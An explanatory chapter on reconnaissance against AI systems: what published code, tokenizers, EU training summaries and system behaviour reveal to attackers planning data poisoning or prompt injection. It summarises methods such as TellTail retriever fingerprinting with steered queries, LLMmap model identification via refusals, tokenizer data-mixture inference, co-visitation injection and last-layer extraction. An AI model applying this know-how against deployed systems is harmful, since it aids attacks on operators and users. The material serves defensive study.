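MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI systems in a database called ATLAS and classes this kind of reading as reconnaissance, which means gathering information to plan later operations. MITRE D3FEND's *Search Open Technical Databases* describes how an attacker searches papers, preprints and technical blogs, including work by the victim's employees, to learn how and where the organisation uses AI. MITRE notes that organisations often train open-source architectures on private data. An attacker who learns the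 architecture can therefore build a more realistic "proxy model", ATLAS's term for a surrogate.

MITRE D3FEND's *Search Victim-Owned Websites* covers a target company's own pages, which may describe its AI products and name key staff. Companies sometimes reveal information by accident. In *The Tactics Techniques of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Sestito (2022) observes that attackers often start with no inside knowledge and build it up from open sources, and that marketing departments occasionally post helpful details on Twitter. According to PromptRiskDB, the countermeasure in ATLAS is to limit the public release of information.

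### What each kind of document can tell an outsider

The table matches common kinds of published material to the FAIL dimensions. A model card is a short document about a model's training, uses and limits, and a system card also covers the safeguards around the model.

| Material | What it may disclose | FAIL dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report, model card or system card | Architecture, base model, encoder, kinds of training data | Algorithm, instances |
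| Open weights | The exact parameters of a component | Algorithm, and features if the component is an encoder |
| Source code | Which signals the system reads, and which of them users can change | Features, leverage |
| Tokenizer | The rough mix of languages and code in the data | Instances |
| Product documentation and terms of use | Which files the system accepts, and whether it trains on conversations | Leverage |
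| Job advertisements and patents | Tools the company works with, or methods it has considered | Algorithm, as a hint |

Open weights are the most valuable item for an attack like Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision, which needs the exact encoder. But they help only if the attacker also knows that the company uses that encoder and has not retrained it. The attacker might learn this from a sentence in a conference talk or a job advertisement for an engineer with experience of a certain model. A patent is weaker evidence, because a company can patent a method it never deploys.

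Knowing the features by name may not be enough either. Suciu and colleagues point out that an operator may define some features using data the attacker does not have, such as the rare words in the operator's own training set. They also note that an attacker can sometimes change a secret feature indirectly, without learning its value.

### Twitter's recommendation code

At the end of March 2023, Twitter published much of the code that chose which posts its users saw. Within days, someone filed a report in the code's public repository titled "Recommendation Algorithm Manipulation via mass blocks". On 4 April, jpluimers (2023) recorded in *CVE-2023-29218* that this had become the algorithm's first entry in CVE, the international list of software vulnerabilities.

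*CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an attack that needs no technical skill. A group of accounts agrees to unfollow, mute, block and report one target account, which lowers the target's reputation score. The database classes the result as a denial of service. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), a copy of the entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, or "high". The NVD's rating assumes an attacker with no special privileges and counts only harm to availability.

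Twitter disagreed that this was a flaw, calling the influence of negative signals on ranking "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". On 2 June 2023 MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, marked the entry as disputed and added Twitter's reply. Both positions are reasonable, because a network has to count blocks and reports to serve its users well, but counting them gives every organised group some leverage over ranking.

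In FAIL terms, the code revealed features and showed that ordinary users had leverage over them. It is less clear whether publishing it led to any attack. NVD records exploitation "in March and April 2023", but the code was not public until the end of March, so some of the manipulation may have come earlier. People who organise mass blocking could also have guessed without the code that blocks do harm.

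Published code can add the size of an effect, which is harder to guess. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, found key parameters, feature sets and model weights missing or abstracted, and the data absent. Twitter did publish the multipliers in its formula for ranking posts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, \Pr(a \mid \text{viewer},\ \text{post})$$

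Here $a$ is an action such as a like, $w_a$ is its multiplier, and the probability is a model's prediction that this viewer will take that action. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, quotes the multipliers from an April 2023 Twitter file as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. Suppose the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. These add 0.05 and 0.135 to the score, or 0.185 in total. A predicted 1-in-2,000 chance of a report subtracts 0.1845.

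The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight that Twitter's ranking formula gives to negative feedback, because it lets users teach the system what they do not want to see. The article also noted the risk that people would use the published formula to game the ranking, and said that platforms change these weights often, so published values soon go out of date.

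The attack in the CVE entry fits only the wider definition of poisoning, because the attackers planted data that the system later looked up. The strict definition requires data that a model trains on, whereas the entry describes a reputation score that falls when accounts send negative signals, without any model having to learn. Sestito describes a related case that would meet the strict definition, in which a recommender keeps retraining on clicks, likes and other behaviour that an attacker has polluted. If Twitter trained the model behind the ranking formula on the coordinated reports, the model might have learned to predict more reports for the target's posts, but NVD does not record that this happened.

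### What X has published since

Elon Musk, who owns X (formerly Twitter), announced on 10 January 2026 that the company would publish its new recommendation code within a week and again every four weeks. The company's engineers announced the release on 20 January (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*).

The introduction to a later release, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), dated 15 May, describes a very different system. The developers removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the fixed rules. A retriever with two encoders, one for users and one for posts, finds posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) adapted from the published code of xAI's Grok-1 then ranks the candidate posts. From the viewer's history, it predicts 15 kinds of action, including blocks, mutes and reports, and the system adds up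 the weighted predictions as before. The introduction gives the sign of each group of weights but not the size of the weights.

The May release also includes a trained model, which the CSMaP researchers had lacked in 2023. The model is small, with two transformer layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, and it comes with a program that runs retrieval and ranking in the same order as the live system. An outsider can therefore test ideas on a surrogate built by the victim. However, the surrogate does not reveal the production model's parameters or training data, and results on so small a copy may not transfer.

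xAI was still updating the repository in September. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a blogger who went through a later update with the help of AI, reports about 60 predicted actions and their actual weights. A like counts 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. This source is much weaker than the code itself, but it makes a useful correction. Readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for each viewer, so a single report subtracts no fixed amount from a post.

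A brigade that wanted to lower someone's ranking through this formula would now have to change the model's predictions. If X trains the model on blocks and reports, coordinated reporting would be data poisoning in the strict sense. JOPR cautions that reports might also affect moderation and other systems outside the formula. The blogger also found that the system can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a feed, a detail that would be useful to someone who opens new accounts.

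### What a tokenizer reveals about training data

Developers who keep their training data secret often publish the tokenizer, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their costs. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that an attacker can use the tokenizer to infer the proportions of different languages and kinds of text in the data it was built from.

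Most language models at the time used byte-pair encoding. The program that builds such a tokenizer splits text into words and then into bytes. It counts every pair of neighbours, joins the most frequent pair into a new token and adds this merge to a list. Then it recounts and repeats the process, 100,000 times in the case of GPT-3.5. The finished list is therefore a ranking of what was common in the text. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, a combination typical of program code.

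To turn the list into percentages, the researchers gather sample text for each category, such as French or Python code. They apply the merges to the samples one at a time. At step $t$, the pair $m$ that the tokenizer merged must have been at least as frequent in the secret data as any other pair $p$:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of category $i$, and $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in that category's sample after the earlier merges, adjusted for sample size.

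Take two categories, English and Python, with invented counts. Per thousand characters, "th" occurs 10 times in English and twice in Python, while "se" occurs 4 times in English and 12 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged "se" first and the share of English is $\alpha$, then

$$4\alpha + 12(1-\alpha) \;\ge\; 10\alpha + 2(1-\alpha)$$

so $\alpha$ is at most 0.625. Another merge may set a lower limit, and thousands of merges together leave very little room. Because the samples are not the original data, some constraints will contradict each other. The researchers therefore allow violations and choose the shares that keep the total violation as small as possible.

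They built 100 tokenizers from known mixtures of each kind and tested the method on them. The typical errors below are converted from mean squared errors into percentage points.

| Mixture | Typical error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 0.02 points | 20 points |
| 112 natural languages | 0.01 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 points | 20 points |
| 5 sources (web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code) | 1.3 points | 20 points |
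| 10 natural languages, with samples from a different kind of source | 1.7 points | 12 points |

Languages are easy to separate because they have different vocabularies. Books and web pages in English share most of their words, so the estimate is less exact. The last row is closer to a real attack, where the outsider has to guess what sort of French or German text the developer used.

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to published tokenizers. The table compares their estimates with what they could find in the developers' statements.

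| Model | Weights | Developer's account of the training data | Estimate from the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Open | Named sources with shares, including 82% from two web collections and 4.5% books | 11.3% web, 23.1% books |
| Llama 3 | Open | More than 5% non-English text, in over 30 languages | 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code in the part Meta added |
| GPT-4o | Closed | More multilingual than earlier models | 39.0% non-English |
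| Claude 1 and 2 | Closed | Very little | 57.5% code, 38.8% English |

Nobody outside the companies can check most of these estimates. The method is also seriously limited because a developer may build a tokenizer from different text than it trains the model on. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta did this with LLaMA, for which the estimate in the table is far from the published shares. Some developers borrow tokenizers, so an outsider may end up studying another developer's data. Llama 3's tokenizer contains all 100,000 of GPT-3.5's merges, and several open models reuse GPT-NeoX's. A company can also stop publishing its tokenizer, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

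The method is less useful to a poisoner than its accuracy suggests. It estimates the share of French text but does not identify any French websites. The share also does not determine how much poison to plant, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their proportion. An attacker would mainly use the method to rule things out, for example by finding that a developer used almost no text in the language the attacker planned to write in.

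### The EU's list of scraped websites

European law now requires developers to disclose some of the websites they collect data from. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, whether the model's weights are open or closed. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

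For scraped data, the provider must list the "top 10 % of all domain names determined by the size of the content" scraped. Small and medium-sized companies must list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider must also name its crawlers, describe their behaviour, give the months of collection and describe the types of site scraped. The template's examples of these types include forums and "other user-generated content platforms". For large public datasets, the provider must give a name and a link.

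The next table compares these requirements with X's May 2026 release, on the four facts that matter most to someone planning to poison a component.

| Fact | X's code release, May 2026 | EU summary, for any new general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Design published, with a small trained version | No separate entry |
| Base model | Transformer adapted from Grok-1 | Name required if the provider modified a model already on the EU market |
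| Training sources | Users' histories of likes, replies and other actions, without the data | Leading scraped domains, large public datasets, general descriptions of the rest |
| Use of user feedback | Central to the system | Yes or no, for conversations with the model and for the provider's other services |

X's release is much more useful to an attacker for building a surrogate model, while the EU summary is more useful for deciding where to place poisoned data. Providers of closed models must also publish the EU summary.

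The final template requires less disclosure than campaigners wanted. Open Future (2024), which supported wide disclosure, proposed a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data. A draft by the AI Office (2025) kept a separate list for each type but covered the top 10% of domains. The final template allows a single list for all types and does not require disclosure of the exact mix of sources.

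The Commission says disclosure lets copyright holders find out whether a developer used their sites, helps people exercise their data-protection rights, and lets researchers examine a model's likely gaps and risks. It also lets companies that build on a model judge how varied its data is. Those companies could use the same list to judge their exposure to poisoning, for instance if much of the text came from forums that anyone can join. The Commission also takes trade secrets and confidential business information into account in the notice, so it asks for less detail about licensed data than about scraped data.

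Poisoning is another argument for keeping the list of scraped domains secret, because an attacker might use it to decide where to publish. Famous sites on the list would help an attacker little, since anybody could guess them, but a developer that scraped ten million domains would have to name a tenth of them. Many of those million domains could be small sites with open comment sections or lapsed registrations. Carlini and colleagues' attack on image datasets began with a search for expired domains like these.

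Buying a domain today affects every later download of an image dataset that links to it, whereas a training summary describes pages that the developer has already copied. An attack based on the summary works only if the crawler returns for the next model and the new text survives filtering, and the summary gives little information about filtering. It also lists only whole sites, such as "example.com", rather than individual pages. The summary probably helps an attacker choose between sites more than it makes an otherwise impossible attack possible.

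The answer about user data may be more useful to an attacker than the domains. A provider that ticks "yes" for conversations with its model confirms part of what Hillel and colleagues' rater had to assume, but does not reveal whether it uses the ratings. The router company's customers would learn less, because the template leaves out customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, and its mandatory parts do not cover documents that a system only retrieves. A forum poster could not tell from the language model's summary whether the support assistant searches the forum.

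## What the system's behaviour reveals

An outsider doesn't need to read anything the company has published to find out whether the support assistant searches the forum. They can post a harmless invented detail, such as a nickname for one router's reset button, and ask the assistant about that button the next day. If the assistant repeats the nickname, the post has reached it. The test requires a forum account and query access, and unlike reading a technical report, it leaves traces in the company's records.

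### Timing as a sign of retrieval

How quickly the assistant's answer changes shows how the post reached it. A search index can take in a new page within hours, but a developer normally collects and filters text long before a model trained on it goes into service. One forum post is also unlikely to have changed the answer through training, since Souly and colleagues found that even 100 poisoned documents failed to plant their backdoor. The outsider should ask the question once before posting and again later from a different account, because otherwise the assistant may be repeating something from the conversation or from stored notes.

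A failed test is much weaker evidence. The index may not have been updated yet, the retriever may have preferred other passages, or the language model may have ignored the post. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the assistant does or does not search the forum, and that a suitable post would surface 60% of the time if it did. After one failure, the probability that the assistant searches the forum is still

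$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

Repeating the question a minute later adds little, because an index that has not been updated will produce the same failure again.

Early in 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a test of this kind on commercial products. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), he spent 20 minutes writing an article that named him the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and published it on his own website. He invented the contests and some of the competitors, and the others were colleagues who had agreed to appear. Within a day, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

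The delay of a day or less points to retrieval, and eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* also attributes the result to chatbots sometimes searching the live web instead of answering from memory. Germain used a personal website and needed no knowledge of any model. But he chose a subject that must have had almost no competing pages, so the test does not establish that one new page could displace well-documented facts, or how often such an attack would succeed. It also doesn't identify the retriever in any of the products. Claude may have answered differently because it did not search, its search missed the page, or it read the page but discounted it.

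Google later changed its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026) attributes the change to the BBC investigation. Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced.

An outsider who cannot plant a page may still be able to detect retrieval. Many products list their sources under each answer, which shows that they use it. For services that show only an answer, Jiang and colleagues published a method called RAG-ID in 2026. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) reports that RAG-ID detects from a service's responses alone whether it uses RAG, and helps to identify the language model and document collection behind it.

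### Comparing search results to find the retriever

An attacker who wants a document to appear no matter what customers ask may also need to know which retriever the system uses. Garra and colleagues developed a method, TellTail, to identify it using only queries to the running system.

The researchers installed each of 53 embedding models as the retriever in a test system, which usually searched 8.8 million web passages from a standard collection called MS MARCO. The simulated attacker had access to 19 of the models and had to name the one in use or answer that it was not among them. The researchers tested three levels of output. At the most open level, the system shows the passages in ranked order, as a search service does. At the next, it shows the top few passages in no particular order, like a chatbot that lists its sources. At the most closed level, it shows only the answer a language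 model writes from the passages.

When the passages are visible, ordinary questions are enough. The attacker sends the system 20 questions and puts all the passages it returns into a small collection. They then search this small collection with each candidate retriever, using the same questions, and compare the results with the original ones. A candidate's score is

$$a(R) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{\pi}_R(q)_{1..k} = \pi_*(q)_{1..k}\big]$$

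where $Q$ is the set of questions, $\pi_*(q)_{1..k}$ is the system's top $k$ passages for question $q$, and $\hat{\pi}_R(q)_{1..k}$ is the candidate's top $k$ from the small collection. The bracket counts 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The attacker accepts only a candidate that matches on every question.

The small collection can replace the full one because the retriever scores each passage separately. Suppose the system returns passages A, B and C for one question and D, E and F for another. For the first question, A, B and C scored higher than millions of other passages, including D, E and F. A candidate that matches the system's retriever will therefore rank A, B and C first among the six, in the same order, while a wrong candidate might put B ahead of A.

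When the system showed its passages in order, an attacker could identify the retriever in all 53 cases using 20 questions and the top two passages. A single question was enough when the system showed the top ten.

When the system hides the order of its passages, the attacker can't see a swap between A and B, and can rule out a wrong candidate retriever only if it retrieves a passage such as D. If the two questions are about thunderstorms and the capital of France, almost any retriever will keep their passages apart. With 20 unrelated questions and no order, the attacker picked the right candidate at most 58% of the time, even when the system showed 50 passages per question. Garra and colleagues instead asked 20 questions about one subject, the Harry Potter books. Many of the collected passages were then plausible answers to several of the questions, and the retrievers disagreed about which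 to choose. Success rose to about 95% when the system showed five passages, but was only 69.8% with three.

The retriever may be easier to identify when the system searches a company's own documents rather than MS MARCO, because a company's documents are all about similar things. The researchers repeated the tests on about 2,400 medical passages. Even questions on randomly chosen medical topics identified the retriever every time once the system showed more than five passages without their order. The router company's help pages also cover a narrow subject, so its assistant's retriever would probably be quite easy to identify if the assistant listed its sources.

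### Steering one retriever but not the others

If the system shows only an answer, there are no passages to compare. For this case Garra and colleagues built queries that make one retriever fetch passages on an unrelated subject. A query might begin with a harmless question about George Washington and end in a string of words and fragments calculated to pull the search towards Harry Potter:

$$s_R = \arg\max_{s} \; \mathrm{sim}\big(R(q \,\Vert\, s),\; z_R\big)$$

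Here $R$ is the candidate retriever, $q$ is the harmless question, $s$ is the added string, and $q \,\Vert\, s$ is $q$ followed by $s$. The target $z_R$ is the average of the candidate's embeddings for ten passages about Harry Potter, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close two embeddings are. The query also asks the system to describe the material it was given. If the answer describes Harry Potter, the string has worked, which suggests that the system uses that candidate.

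To calculate the strings, the attacker needs a copy of each candidate or at least access to its embeddings. One of the 19 candidates was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose parameters are secret, so the researchers calculated strings for it through OpenAI's paid service.

At first the strings worked on too many retrievers, because the calculation tended to pick words from the target passage, and any retriever will connect the word "telescope" with a passage about telescopes. In a version of the test that aimed at single passages, the string brought the target into the top three 99.4% of the time on the intended retriever, but also 56.2% of the time on the others. The researchers then barred the words in the target passage and others close to them in meaning, which usually ruled out half the retriever's vocabulary. The strings then had to rely on peculiarities of the intended retriever,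 and the rates fell to 91.4% on that retriever and 3.0% on the others.

An attacker can identify a system's retriever by trying strings that each work on only one retriever until one succeeds. The method depends on strings transferring poorly between retrievers, which is a handicap for someone planting documents. Garra and colleagues adapted their calculation from a method for poisoning document collections. On the retriever it was built for, a query returned an average of 90.4 passages about Harry Potter in the top 100, compared with 3.8 on another retriever.

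In the test with answers only, the attacker used ten queries per candidate, 190 in all, and another language model judged whether each answer was about Harry Potter. A candidate passed if more than half of its queries succeeded, and the attacker named it only if no other candidate passed. The table compares the main results.

| What the outsider sees | Method | Queries sent | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
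| At least the top two passages, in order | Ordinary questions | 20 | 100% |
| Top five passages, unordered | Ordinary questions on one subject | 20 | about 95% |
| Top three passages, unordered | Ordinary questions on one subject | 20 | 69.8% |
| Top three passages, unordered | Steered queries | 400 | 94.3% |
| Answer only | Steered queries | 190 | 92.5% |
| Answer only, in an OpenWebUI installation | Steered queries | 190 | 83.0% |

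These figures look slightly better than they are, because "not on my list" was the correct answer for 34 of the 53 retrievers. An attacker who gave that answer every time, without sending any queries, would score 64%. The results for steered queries are well above that baseline, but the 58% for unrelated questions is below it.

### Errors between sibling models

The attacker made few mistakes with the steered queries. The most persistent was identifying nomic-v1 as nomic-v1.5, a closely related version of the same model on the list. In the test with answers only, every query built for nomic-v1.5 also worked on nomic-v1, so a stricter threshold could not have separated them. In the tests with visible passages, the attacker also mistook gte-base for bge-base. Garra and colleagues found no such direct relationship between these two models and do not know why the attacker confused them.

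An error like this would mislead a customer checking that a provider runs the model it advertises, but it probably matters much less to a poisoner. If strings calculated for one version steer the other just as well, planted documents designed using one would probably work on the other too, though the researchers did not test this.

### TellTail on a working application

Real systems often process a question before searching and rerank the results afterwards. To see whether this would defeat TellTail, Garra and colleagues installed OpenWebUI, a widely used open application for chatting with a collection of documents. They loaded it with several computer science textbooks and a Harry Potter novel, which made up 13.7% of the indexed text. The application cut the documents into chunks in its usual way and had a language model turn each user message into search queries. The researchers also switched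 on a reranker, which narrowed the retriever's top 100 chunks to three. As before, the attacker saw only the final answers.

The attacker identified the retriever, or correctly said it was not on the list, in 44 of 53 cases. In three of the nine errors, the attacker failed to recognise a listed retriever, so 16 of the 19 listed retrievers were identified correctly. The other six errors involved unlisted retrievers that responded to a listed candidate's queries. If the attacker named a retriever in each of those six cases, 16 of the 22 names were correct, or 73%. Poison designed for the named retriever would then be wasted effort in roughly a quarter of cases, unless the attacker had confused siblings.

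The researchers think the six false matches may have occurred because the collection covered only two subjects. The queries began with a question about computer science, so a string that merely pushed the search away from that subject would lead it to Harry Potter, the only other one. These false matches might not occur in a company's collection that covers many subjects.

Query rewriting was the main reason steered queries failed. It reduced the share that filled the top three places with Harry Potter chunks on the intended retriever from 96.3% to 84.2%, even though the attacker sent a message before each query asking the application not to alter what came next. The effect varied a lot between retrievers, and for one of the three that the attacker missed, only one query in ten still worked. Cutting the strings short had an even larger effect: with half of the string left, 35.3% of the queries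 worked, and with a quarter of it, 2.1%. A company might therefore make identification much harder by shortening or paraphrasing questions before searching and not letting users switch this off by asking. Garra and colleagues did not test such a defence against an attacker who had prepared for it.

Reranking made almost no difference. In 6,395 pairs of runs, the retriever received the same search query with and without the reranker, and the reranker never changed whether all three final chunks were about Harry Potter. With rewriting on, about 70% of the queries filled all 100 places in the reranker's input with chunks about the intended subject, so the reranker could not select anything else.

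### Limits of the TellTail results

The attacker can only identify a retriever that is on their list of candidates. If a company trains its own retriever, or fine-tunes a public one enough to change its behaviour, the attacker should find either no match or a closely related model. Most companies probably use a public model. The attacker can add candidates to the list, but each one requires at least ten more steered queries.

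Garra and colleagues ran every test on their own installations, including OpenWebUI. They tested systems that search by embeddings and left hybrid search to later work. The steered queries look like nonsense to a person, and 190 of them in a short time would stand out in a log. The researchers expect that other techniques could make these queries read more naturally. The 20 ordinary questions would be much harder to notice.

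They also planted no documents after identifying the retriever. The tests by Qian and by Shao and colleagues show that knowing the retriever helps a poisoner, but they did not include identifying it, so none of these experiments shows how often the whole attack would succeed.

Garra and colleagues conclude that hiding the embedding model gives little protection against someone who can query the system. But a forum poster without query access still has to guess which model the system uses.

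### Identifying the language model

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that asking a system which language model it uses gives unreliable answers. Only one of the models tested could state its exact version. Several open models gave their name as ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, probably because their makers had trained them on text from those products. An operator can also give the model a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

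Wrong answers can still be useful, because different models are wrong in different ways. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions with two properties:

$$\text{high } \; \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(M_v(q), M_{v'}(q))\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{low } \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(M_v(q)), s'(M_v(q)))\big]$$

In these expressions, $M_v(q)$ is the answer model version $v$ gives to question $q$, and $d$ measures how different two answers are. $s$ and $s'$ are different ways of deploying the same version, such as with different system prompts or amounts of randomness. A good question therefore gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model however it is deployed.

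Harmful requests help identify a model because safety training makes most models refuse them whatever the system prompt says, and the wording of the refusal differs from version to version. The researchers also used questions about the model's own training, ethical questions with a predictable answer, and sentences that mix several languages. From about 50 candidates, they chose eight questions that worked well together. They included some weaker questions because these distinguished models that the others did not.

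A small neural network then identifies the model from the eight answers. To train it, the researchers simulated applications with 60 different system prompts, varying amounts of randomness, and additions such as RAG. When the system's model was one of 42 candidate versions, the network identified the right one more than 95% of the time. It could even distinguish two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 that differ in how much text they can process at once. A second version of the tool stores a signature for each model in a database, so users can add new models without retraining the tool.

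Later evidence suggests that modified models are harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested the second version of LLMmap, as a comparison for another method, on tracing 22 models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11. It was not designed for this task, but the result suggests that a company's own fine-tuning can hide the origin of its language model fairly well. That would hinder an attacker who relied on subliminal learning and so had to know the base model. Garra and colleagues mention another tool, ErrorTrace, that assigns a model to its family from the pattern of its mistakes.

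Someone who plants documents gains less from knowing the language model than from knowing the retriever. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the same planted texts misled several different language models about equally often. Knowing the language model is more useful for prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated a two-stage attack that first identified the model and then calculated an injection for that version. If the model is open, the attacker can do the calculation on a downloaded copy. If it is closed, they can use the developer's own paid service and send the target far fewer suspicious requests.

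### Unmasking models on voting leaderboards

Some public leaderboards rank AI models by votes. A visitor compares outputs from two models, picks the better output, and learns the models' names only afterwards, if at all. The ranking is fair only if voters cannot recognise the models beforehand. Garra and colleagues cite Naseh and colleagues (2026), who identified the models behind text-to-image leaderboards.

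Someone who can recognise a model can vote for it over its rivals whenever it appears, and vote honestly or abstain when it doesn't. If the models stayed anonymous, a dishonest voter would have to guess, and wrong guesses would partly cancel out the right ones. The identification can be imperfect, because a voter who recognises the favoured model correctly 90% of the time still casts nine votes in ten as intended. Each vote has little influence because it counts only once, and the overall effect depends on how many genuine votes the site receives and how well it detects organised voting. Skewed votes could also poison a model if a developer trained it on them, much like the ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

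### From observation to poisoning in recommender systems

An older attack covered every step from watching a system's output to poisoning its data. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Guolei Yang, Neil Zhenqiang Gong and Ying Cai studied the lists on shopping and video sites that show what other visitors to a page also viewed. For each pair of items, such a system counts co-visitations, or visits to both items by the same person. Each item's page then lists the items with the highest counts, usually after adjusting for popularity. An attacker with fake visitors can repeatedly view a popular item and then their own until their item appears on the popular item's list.

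In the simplest design, with no adjustment for popularity, the attacker succeeds when

$$w_{ij} + m > w_{ik}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of genuine co-visitations between the popular item $i$ and the attacker's item $j$, $m$ is the number of fake ones, and $k$ is the last item on the list. If item $k$ has 40 co-visitations and the attacker's item has 5, the attacker needs 36 fake ones. The attacker has a limited number of fake visits to spend and wants to spread them over the items where they will do the most good, so not knowing the counts is expensive.

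The researchers considered three levels of knowledge. An attacker with high knowledge has the site's co-visitation counts, which would normally take an insider or a break-in to get. One with medium knowledge has only the public recommendation lists and each item's public popularity, such as a video's view count. One with low knowledge has only the lists, which show the order of the items but not how far apart they are. View counts narrow this down, because the number of people who visited both of two items cannot exceed the number who visited the less popular one. If the last item on a list has had 300 views, for example, the attacker knows that about 300 fake co-visitations will be enough in the simple design.

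Yang, Gong and Cai tested the attacks on synthetic data and on live services, including YouTube, Amazon, eBay, Yelp and LinkedIn, and reported that they could change real recommendations. The attacker did not have to identify a model, because the public lists showed how the system worked and whether the fake visits had an effect.

Many recommenders have since replaced simple counts with neural networks. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) found in offline experiments that fake users with calculated ratings could still promote chosen items in such systems. But recommendations have become harder to observe. Yang, Gong and Cai studied lists that appeared on an item's page, where any visitor could see them. X's current system ranks posts for each viewer based on that person's history, so an outsider can see only the feeds of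 accounts they control and has to infer everyone else's.

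## What model extraction and software analysis reveal

Fingerprinting relies on a list of known candidates, so it cannot identify the production version of X's ranking model, which X trains itself. To learn about an unpublished model, an attacker has to rebuild it from its answers (model extraction) or find it in software the developer has distributed.

Extraction began with simple models. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial prediction services that returned an exact probability with each answer. For a logistic regression with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$, the probability $p$ for an input $\mathbf{x}$ satisfies

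$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$$

Every answer therefore gives one linear equation, and an attacker who sends one more query than the model has features can solve for all the weights. In 2017 Papernot and colleagues carried out an evasion attack using only the labels the target returned. They had the target classify artificial inputs, trained a substitute model on the answers, and used the substitute to design inputs that the target misclassified. Oh and colleagues showed in 2018 that outputs can also reveal a network's design. They trained many small digit classifiers, then trained another model to predict details such as a classifier's number of layers and the optimiser used to train it from the classifier's answers. The optimiser could matter to a poisoner, since Schwarzschild and colleagues later found that some clean-label attacks weakened when it changed.

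### Recovering a language model's last layer

Methods that copied small networks exactly did not work on large language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the models' size, their more complicated components and the limited precision of their outputs, among other things. Its attack started at the output end of the network and recovered only the last layer.

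A language model finishes its calculation with a hidden vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. The last layer turns this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden vector, $W$ is a fixed matrix with one row per token and $d$ columns, and $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the width $d$. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of the first LLaMA models ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

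Take a toy model with five tokens and a width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose five prompts produce the hidden vectors $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$, $(5,5)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(4,3)$. The attacker never sees these, only the five outputs, which are the columns of

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 5 & 2 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 & 5 & -1 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 & 10 & 1 & 7 \\ 4 & 7 & 15 & 3 & 11 \\ -1 & 2 & 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

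The third column is twice the first plus the second. The fourth is the second minus the first, and the fifth is the sum of the first two. Only two columns are independent, so $Q$ has rank two, whereas five unrelated lists of five numbers would normally have rank five. The rank stays at two however many prompts the attacker adds, because every output is a combination of the two columns of $W$. In general, the rank is at most $d$ and reaches $d$ once the prompts are numerous and varied enough.

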